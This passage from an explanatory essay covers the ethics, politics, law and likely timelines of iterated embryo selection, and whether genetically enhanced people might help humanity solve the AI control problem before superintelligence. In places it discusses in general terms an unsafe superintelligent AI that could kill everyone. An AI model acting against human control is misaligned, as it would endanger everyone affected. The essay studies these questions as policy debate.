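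Siegel's case is the stronger one. Early IVF offered infertile couples something they could not get any other way, whereas most users of IES could have a healthy child by ordinary means. The argument from non-existence is also too broad, since it would equally excuse a clinic that knowingly chose an embryo with a painful disease. And nobody could establish beforehand the potential benefit that Sparrow mentions, because, as he says himself, the only way to find out whether a genome gives a child enhanced abilities is to create the child and follow its life. Sparrow is openly hostile to human enhancement, though *In vitro eugenics* is easily mistaken for advocacy. He wanted to show that IES is defensible by the standards bioethicists already apply to other technologies, and that people who find this disturbing should reconsider those standards.

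### The case for choosing the best child

The philosopher Julian Savulescu coined the term "procreative beneficence" for the claim that parents have moral reason to choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. The argument starts from a judgment most people accept, that a couple would seem to do wrong by picking an embryo with a severe genetic disease when they could as easily pick one without it. Their choice would harm nobody in particular, because picking the other embryo would produce a different child. The reason to avoid the disease must therefore be how well the resulting life would go, and this also applies to choices between healthy embryos. Parents would then have moral reason to select for greater intelligence if it makes a life go better.

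Sparrow reports that Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu examined at length how laboratory-made gametes could strengthen this kind of selection, and advocated using them for it. Plentiful eggs would let a couple choose from a hundred embryos instead of ten, which would add about 7 IQ points with a very good polygenic score. In *Drawing the line on in vitro gametogenesis*, Notini, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) also reject the usual approach of allowing therapeutic uses of the technology and forbidding non-therapeutic ones, because they find the distinction hard to apply in practice and dubious in theory.

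IES raises a problem for the principle of procreative beneficence. Savulescu applies the principle only to a couple's own genetic offspring. Sparrow calls this limit unprincipled, because concern for how well a child's life goes is no reason to favor the parents' genes. Without this limit, if IES worked, the principle would require almost every couple to have a genetically unrelated child produced by IES, since that child could be expected to have a better life than one of their own. Most couples would refuse, and Sparrow takes this as evidence against the principle, because it implies that nearly all parents are to blame.

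Defenders can avoid this problem by treating the reason as one of several, which a wish for kinship may outweigh. This is sensible, but it removes most of the argument's force. If parents are permitted to put their own genes ahead of 58 extra points, they are presumably permitted to put other things ahead of those points too.

### Who defines "best"

Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, raised a different objection to the principle. Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris present enhancement as a matter of free individual choice, unlike the old eugenics, which was coercive and concerned with the health of the "race". But Sparrow argued that if parents should maximise a child's expected welfare, then one genome will almost always be best in any given environment, and all parents should want it. This concern is theoretical when each couple has five embryos to choose from. A finished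 IES line, however, could supply very large numbers of closely similar embryos, so many families could have nearly the same child.

A child's expected welfare also depends on other people's prejudices. In a racist, sexist or homophobic society, a child will on average do better with the favoured skin colour, sex and sexual orientation, so the principle seems to imply that parents should select for these traits. Savulescu answers that people should respond to injustice with social remedies. Sparrow replies that this sacrifices the individual child to a social goal, which advocates of the new eugenics promised not to do.

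USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* mentions a company that has already ranked embryos by predicted household income as well as cognitive ability. An income score will reflect whatever traits a society rewards with higher pay, whether or not the reward is deserved. But parents' actual choices are less uniform than Sparrow's argument suggests. Kheriaty (2025), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing and In Vitro Gametogenesis*, cites a study in which white parents having a first child chose female embryos 70 per cent of the time, while parents of Indian and Chinese descent were more likely to choose boys. Both patterns trouble Kheriaty, who expects screening to move on from disease to selecting for "smarter" children.

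Critics concerned with disability argue that the procedure harms people who already exist. Baylis (2017), in *The Ethics of In Vitro Gametogenesis*, argues that pursuing genetic parenthood through such technologies stigmatises people by suggesting that some genes are better than others, and so promotes a modern kind of eugenics. The charge is weaker against ordinary screening, because a couple can avoid a disease in their child without thinking less of anyone who has it. It is harder to dismiss for IES, because a programme aiming at 100 extra IQ points treats the whole present range of human intelligence as something to leave behind. If it succeeded, people of average ability could be treated much as people with learning disabilities are now.

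In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) address the fear that embryo selection would make people too similar. They regard general intelligence as useful for almost any purpose, but think most personality traits involve trade-offs. Openness is associated with creativity and, mildly, with delusion and depression. Neuroticism can cripple a person, or drive achievement in someone who is also clever and conscientious. They cite evidence that a varied group may solve a hard problem better than an equally large group of very bright people who think alike, so choices that suit each family could leave everyone worse off. They would still leave most decisions to informed parents. Where the law must prevent serious harm, they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone to having officials review each family's choice.

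Their examples concern separate couples, whose differing tastes would preserve some variety. IES could leave those decisions to the few laboratories that own the lines. A cap on births from any one line would be the kind of simple rule they recommend, and some countries already cap births from one sperm donor.

### From a few families to a whole society

A table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, adapted from his paper with Shulman, sets out how much would change at different levels of use. The rows are the share of children conceived with selection: about 0.25 per cent, 10 per cent, or more than 90 per cent. The columns are four techniques, with the gain from each in IQ points: choosing the best of two embryos (4), the best of ten (12), the best of a hundred (19), and IES (100 or more).

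If 10 per cent of children gain 12 IQ points from embryo selection, Bostrom expects a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates to be enhanced. The normal distribution of IQ supports this, because a small rise in a group's average greatly increases its share of very high scores. If the selected children come from average families, they would make up about a third of people with IQs above 130 and just over half of those above 145. With a gain of only 6 points, closer to what sellers can now plausibly claim, they would still make up more than a quarter of those above 145.

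In the table, if 0.25 per cent of births used IES, the selected children would come to dominate the ranks of elite scientists, attorneys, physicians and engineers. In the United States that share would be roughly 9,000 births a year. If these children had an average IQ of 160, far below Shulman and Bostrom's figure, about 4,500 a year would exceed 160, compared with some 115 conceived in the ordinary way. For adoption of 10 per cent and above, the table's only entry is "Posthumanity".

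Whether IES would entrench a ruling class depends partly on who owns the cell lines. Bostrom notes that IES would be expensive but need only be done once, because the finished cells could supply embryos for many families. A government could give them away, or a company could charge whatever the rich would pay. In *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion, one participant feared falling social mobility and even separatism, since the new elite might be related to nobody outside it. Another replied that people love parents they aren't genetically related to, whether they were adopted or conceived with donor sperm and eggs. The same participant added that smarter people tend to be less xenophobic, and that Singapore's very able governing elite is unusually open to low-skilled guest workers. The Singapore example offers limited reassurance, because it is one country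 and its guest workers do not have the rights of citizens.

Bostrom also thought that a state might pay its citizens to use selection and choose the traits itself. Besides intelligence, he listed "docility, obedience, submissiveness, conformity, risk-aversion, or cowardice, outside of the ruling clan". Anomaly and colleagues put the heritability of the main personality traits at about 40 to 60 per cent, so a state could in principle select for such traits if the polygenic scores were good enough. This would be easier with IES than with ordinary selection, because a state that controlled the lines from which embryos came would not have to supervise millions of couples' choices.

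Pressure to use IES would spread even without government compulsion. Countries that refused it would risk becoming what Bostrom calls "cognitive backwaters", and parents who refused it would see selected children take the places at elite schools. This weakens the claim that free choice separates the new eugenics from the old, because parents who use IES only so that their child can keep up have little practical choice, even if the law lets them refuse. The pressure would build slowly, however, because the first selected children would need about twenty years to show their abilities.

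### Public opinion and the law

Bostrom argued that attitudes could shift in as little as a decade once the technology was shown to work, citing IVF as a precedent. Some years before the first IVF birth in 1978, 18 per cent of Americans said they would use it if they were infertile, and shortly after the birth 53 per cent said so. In 2004, 28 per cent approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, compared with 68 per cent for avoiding a fatal childhood disease. Later surveys cited in the EA Forum entry found 13 per cent approval of testing embryos for intelligence in 2009 and 19 per cent in 2015. These surveys give no sign of a rise in approval since 2004, though their samples and questions differed too much to establish a decline.

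More recent survey answers appear more favourable when the question is about personal use. In a survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, 38 per cent of Americans said they would more likely than not use polygenic screening, if it were free and safe, to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. Companies such as Nucleus now openly sell predictions of IQ, so the choice is no longer hypothetical for some parents.

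The comparison with IVF is weak in two ways. First, the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, immediately showed that the procedure worked, whereas a newborn selected for intelligence looks like any other, and a gain of 5 IQ points might never be noticeable in one child. IES children might stand out by school age, which makes a sudden change of opinion more plausible for IES than for single-round selection. Second, IVF gave infertile couples the genetic child they already wanted, but IES would require parents to give up some or all of their genetic relatedness to the child, and Siegel and Mertes both doubt that many would.

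British law would block the last step of the procedure, the transfer of an embryo to a woman. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets a clinic transfer an embryo only if the egg came from a woman's ovaries and the sperm from a man's testes, which excludes gametes grown from stem cells. It also limits embryo testing mainly to serious medical conditions, so a clinic may not test embryos to select for intelligence. Scientists need a licence to create embryos for research, and a programme to breed for intelligence would be unlikely to get one because the research must serve a recognised purpose, such as understanding infertility or disease.

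The United States has no comparable statute. No federal law forbids selecting embryos for IQ or making gametes from stem cells, although a clinic would probably need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to start a pregnancy with such gametes. Congress has restricted the work mainly through spending bills. One provision, in force since 1996, bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. Another, added in 2015, stops the FDA from considering trials in which an embryo carries a deliberate heritable genetic modification. Selection does not change genes directly, so it is unclear whether the 2015 provision would cover IES. Neither provision prevents a privately funded laboratory from running the intermediate rounds in a state that permits embryo research.

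## Enhanced humans and artificial intelligence as routes to superintelligence

Bostrom discussed IES in *Superintelligence* because he wanted to know which technologies could produce minds far more capable than any alive today. He concluded that biotechnology can achieve at least weak forms of superintelligence. He also concluded that the prospect of enhanced humans makes advanced machine intelligence more plausible, because enhanced people might build it even if we could not. In his view, anyone thinking about the later part of this century has to allow for a generation of genetically enhanced voters, inventors and scientists.

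### How far biology could go, and how fast

Even if the average person conceived through IES matched the most intelligent human who has ever lived, one such person would not greatly outperform everyone else in virtually all domains. But Bostrom thought a large population of them, with suitable education and communications, might do so together, as what he called a collective superintelligence. He saw no reason to think evolution had already produced the best brain biology can build. He thought humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and hold that position only because we got there first. This is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but how much of it IES could use depends on the genetic scores and on whether gains keep adding up far outside the normal range.

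Machines could ultimately become much more intelligent than enhanced humans. Bostrom noted that the transistors of 2014 worked on a timescale ten million times shorter than that of neurons. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a processor of that time ran through about two billion cycles. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because a computer may need many operations to do what one neuron does. Engineers can also copy a trained AI system in hours and edit it afterwards, whereas every enhanced person has to be raised and taught from birth.

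Bostrom also expected the biological route to be less abrupt. He described the growth of any system's intelligence with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the recalcitrance of genetic enhancement to start high, while selective breeding over many lifetimes was the only method. It would fall once cheap testing and iterated embryo selection became available, then rise again as breeders used up the best variants that people already carry. But even when recalcitrance is low, each new generation needs two decades to grow up. Bostrom therefore thought biology could support a slow transition to superintelligence, over decades or centuries, but was very unlikely to support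 one within months or years.

A participant in *SRG 4* made the same point by adapting an argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The participant replaced the machine with an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people. The logic still works, but three rounds of improvement would take more than sixty years.

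### Adding up the delays

In 2014 Bostrom estimated when genetic selection of any kind would start to matter to society. He allowed five to ten years to gather enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to start using it, and twenty to twenty-five years for the children to become productive. That adds up to 35 to 45 years, or a date between 2049 and 2059. He concluded that a significant effect was unlikely before the middle of the century.

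Twelve years later, companies sell genetic scores for IQ, so the first stage is at least partly complete, but uptake has barely begun. If the remaining 30 to 35 years start now, the projected date is 2056 to 2061, a little later than Bostrom's. A small group of enhanced people could have an effect sooner, because that would not require ten years of uptake, but a child conceived in early 2027 will not turn 20 until late 2047.

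IES would take longer still, because nobody can yet make mature human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Bostrom quoted an expert who put human use of such gametes "10 or even 50 years in the future", and noted that at least ten years normally pass between a proof of concept and clinical use. The table below shows two cases. Their starting dates are illustrative assumptions, and both are optimistic given the state of the laboratory work.

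| Stage | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Mature human eggs and sperm from stem cells | 2030 | 2035 |
| Safety studies | none (2030) | 10 years (2045) |
| Ten rounds of selection | 6 months each (2035) | 1 year each (2055) |
| First births | 2036 | 2056 |
| First children turn 20 | 2056 | 2076 |

A laboratory could run some of the safety studies alongside the rounds of selection, which would shorten the slower case by several years. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a critical essay on enhancement as an alternative to AI, reaches similar dates by different reasoning. It allows 15 to 30 years before anyone could deploy the technology widely, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and some further years for them to solve anything, for a total of at least 40 to 50 years. That estimate includes artificial wombs and large-scale gene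 editing, neither of which a modest IES programme would need. AI might well speed up the laboratory stages, but the children would still take as long to grow up.

In 2014, the two routes seemed likely to mature at about the same time. In an essay for The Conversation that year, Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, though he thought it could come much sooner or much later. AI has since moved far ahead, and AI systems now prove long-open mathematical conjectures, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

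This progress makes Bostrom's second conclusion much less important. He offered enhanced humans as a fallback in case ordinary researchers could not build advanced AI, but those researchers have since made great progress without them. His third conclusion now applies mainly if AI stalls or governments stop it, because otherwise the first IES children would grow up in a world that AI had already changed.

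### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Enhancement could also affect how people build AI. In his essay for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence would be to enhance human cognition first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He expected smarter computer scientists to bring forward the day when machines overtake us, not to help people keep up with them. He still favored enhancement because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

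Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* gives the full argument. If enhancement sped up everything equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and nothing important would change. Its effect therefore depends on what it speeds up most. Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. "State risks", such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulate for as long as humanity remains exposed to them, which is a reason to hurry. A "step risk" comes from a single transition and depends on how well prepared people are when they make it, so going faster does not reduce it proportionally, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk, and that state risks were low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger.

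The danger from a step risk depends on how much people have learned about the control problem (how to make sure that a superintelligent machine is safe and beneficial) by the time they face it. Faster research leaves fewer years to prepare but gets more done in each year, so the two effects seem at first to cancel out. Bostrom expected enhancement to bring a net benefit, for two reasons. He believed that the control problem depends on exceptional insight more than AI development does, since AI developers can learn by trial and error. He also thought that a smarter society would be more likely to notice the problem and take it seriously. He accepted that enhancement would merely bring forward a danger that people can learn to manage only through long experience, such as a new weapon that made every war a threat to civilisation.

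A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first of those reasons. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 40 years at the present pace. If enhancement doubled the speed of AI research and tripled the speed of safety research, AI would arrive in 20 years, and researchers would have done 60 years' worth of safety work by then. If enhancement instead tripled the speed of AI research and doubled the speed of safety research, AI would arrive in about 13 years, with only about 27 years' worth of safety work done.

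In *New Paper*, an October 2013 notice announcing Shulman and Bostrom's work, MIRI described IES as possibly one of only two ways to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of a good outcome. The other was whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. MIRI could not tell whether the odds would improve or worsen. Work on AI in general is easier to divide among many people than work on what MIRI then called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. A large new supply of clever people might therefore do more to speed up dangerous AI than Friendly AI.

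Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, discussed five considerations the same year and was unconvinced by most of them. One was that Friendly AI might be so hard that it needs a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI with enough time and computing power. Muehlhauser doubted this, because he thought the second group could also work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. Another was that safety researchers might keep an enhancement technique to themselves. He considered that very hard, unless the technique was so dangerous (he imagined a 10 per cent chance of cancer) that only the most committed would use it. This exception could not apply to IES, because the child would bear the risk.

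He gave more weight to the effect on the economy. A powerful technique would probably spread widely and speed up growth and science in general, and he reluctantly leaned toward the view that a world that advanced more slowly had better chances. Enhancement might also make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them recognised the danger, but Muehlhauser was not confident that these abilities keep improving once IQ passes about 140. He had met too many very clever people with alarming ideas about what an AI should do, and he cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can be intelligent without being rational. Finally, he agreed that enhancement might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge, but he expected the effect to be too small to matter.

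One reader replied that Muehlhauser should have asked how often a team that believes it has built a safe AI is right, and whether a smarter team would be right more often. The later case for enhancement relies heavily on this good reply. However, it doesn't resolve Muehlhauser's worry about rationality, because a very clever person can also be very good at defending a mistake.

The disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI depends on whether safety research mostly needs rare insight or experiments. If it mostly needs insight, enhancement helps it more than it helps AI development, whereas many ordinary researchers with enough time and computers can make progress through experiments. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* somewhat supports the experimental view. Researchers can already copy an AI model, train the copies differently, return to an earlier version when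 something goes wrong, and inspect the model's internal states. These methods give trial and error a larger role in the control problem than Bostrom expected. They may still fail for a system much smarter than the people testing it, which was the case that worried him.

### The revived case for enhancement

Interest in enhancement as a response to AI returned in 2025. In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that governments should shut down the race to superintelligence. After a shutdown, humanity would need some other way to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. On the page *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that making humans smarter currently seems to them the most promising option, though they want several pursued.

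Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists usually correct such mistakes by failing repeatedly, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with superintelligence would kill everyone. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might recognize when they did not understand something, and so expect to succeed only when they would. A second page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might also design better treaties and laws. If they sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to rush toward superhuman AI. The page lists Shulman and Bostrom's paper among its resources and invites biologists and funders to get in touch.

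The newer proposals do not all depend on IES. *How to Make Superbabies*, by the pseudonymous GeneSmith and kman, favors gene editing. It estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above its parents' average, while 500 edits to a single embryo would add about 50 points. Technicians would edit stem cells in several rounds, check the results each time, and then turn a stem cell into an embryo. If that worked, it would avoid the repeated production of eggs and sperm that makes IES so difficult. It would also avoid the wait for ten rounds of crossing, but the child would still need twenty years to grow up.

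Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed the laboratory methods, hopes for a broad change in the population. He has said that large numbers of people drawn from a distribution averaging six standard deviations above the present mean, or an IQ of about 190, would significantly improve humanity's prospects. He does not expect all of them to become great scientists, and he thinks curiosity, courage and wisdom matter too. He also opposes pressing such children into any particular work. This is right, but it makes the plan less dependable, since nobody could be sure how many of them would choose to work on AI safety.

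In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement but did not think there would be enough time for genetically engineered humans to work, though he added "but maybe". He wanted any ban on advanced AI to exempt systems built only for biology, which might speed up research on enhancement. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists proposals for editing genes in the adult brain. Bostrom thought such methods harder to perfect and less likely to produce dramatic gains, because genes have much of their effect while the brain is forming.

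### Whether anyone could trust the enhanced

Yudkowsky and Soares say humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, while an AI that talks like a person may have nothing similar. They accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but consider this risk manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence increases only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

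*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* argues the opposite. Humans have selfish drives, clever ones can deceive for years, and power tends to corrupt them. Nobody can read a person's thoughts or restore an earlier version of their mind. Breeders would control only the genome, and learning how genes shape character would take experiments lasting twenty years each. Since every person is different, one success would not guarantee the next. The essay also argues that human values come mostly from culture and language, which AI systems can learn as well, so humans have no special access to them.

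That argument is strongest for the scenario the essay describes, in which a trillion dollars a year pays for ten million enhanced births at $100,000 each and the new population soon runs the economy. It is weaker for a few thousand enhanced researchers, because societies already depend on brilliant people whose minds they cannot inspect, and use laws and institutions to limit what those people can do. The point about culture also supports the opposing view, because enhanced children who grew up in ordinary families would absorb the same values as their neighbours.

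However, IES fits badly with the condition that intelligence should rise slowly. Its advantage is that it skips the intermediate generations, so the first people born would be the product of ten rounds of selection. A cautious programme could stop after two or three rounds, raise some children, and see what kind of adults they became before going further, but each such check would add about twenty years.

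### How long the pause would have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because even people well past Einstein's level would need years or decades to solve alignment, and companies could build something dangerous before then. Given the dates above, an IES programme starting now would require a halt to AI development until the 2060s at the earliest. The halt would also have to become stricter over time, because some of the enhanced generation might want to advance AI and could do so faster than anyone today.

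No AI company has done anything close to this. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

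Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and its model's alignment, and never presented the delay as a chance to enhance anyone. But if six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for one company in this race, voluntary delays will not add up to the twenty years a single childhood takes. The fallback would need governments, including those of the United States and China, to agree on a ban and enforce it for decades. They would also have to decide what to do about neuroscience. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* points out that a detailed understanding of the brain would let people build AI by copying the brain's methods, and several decades of intensive research on human intelligence could well produce that understanding.
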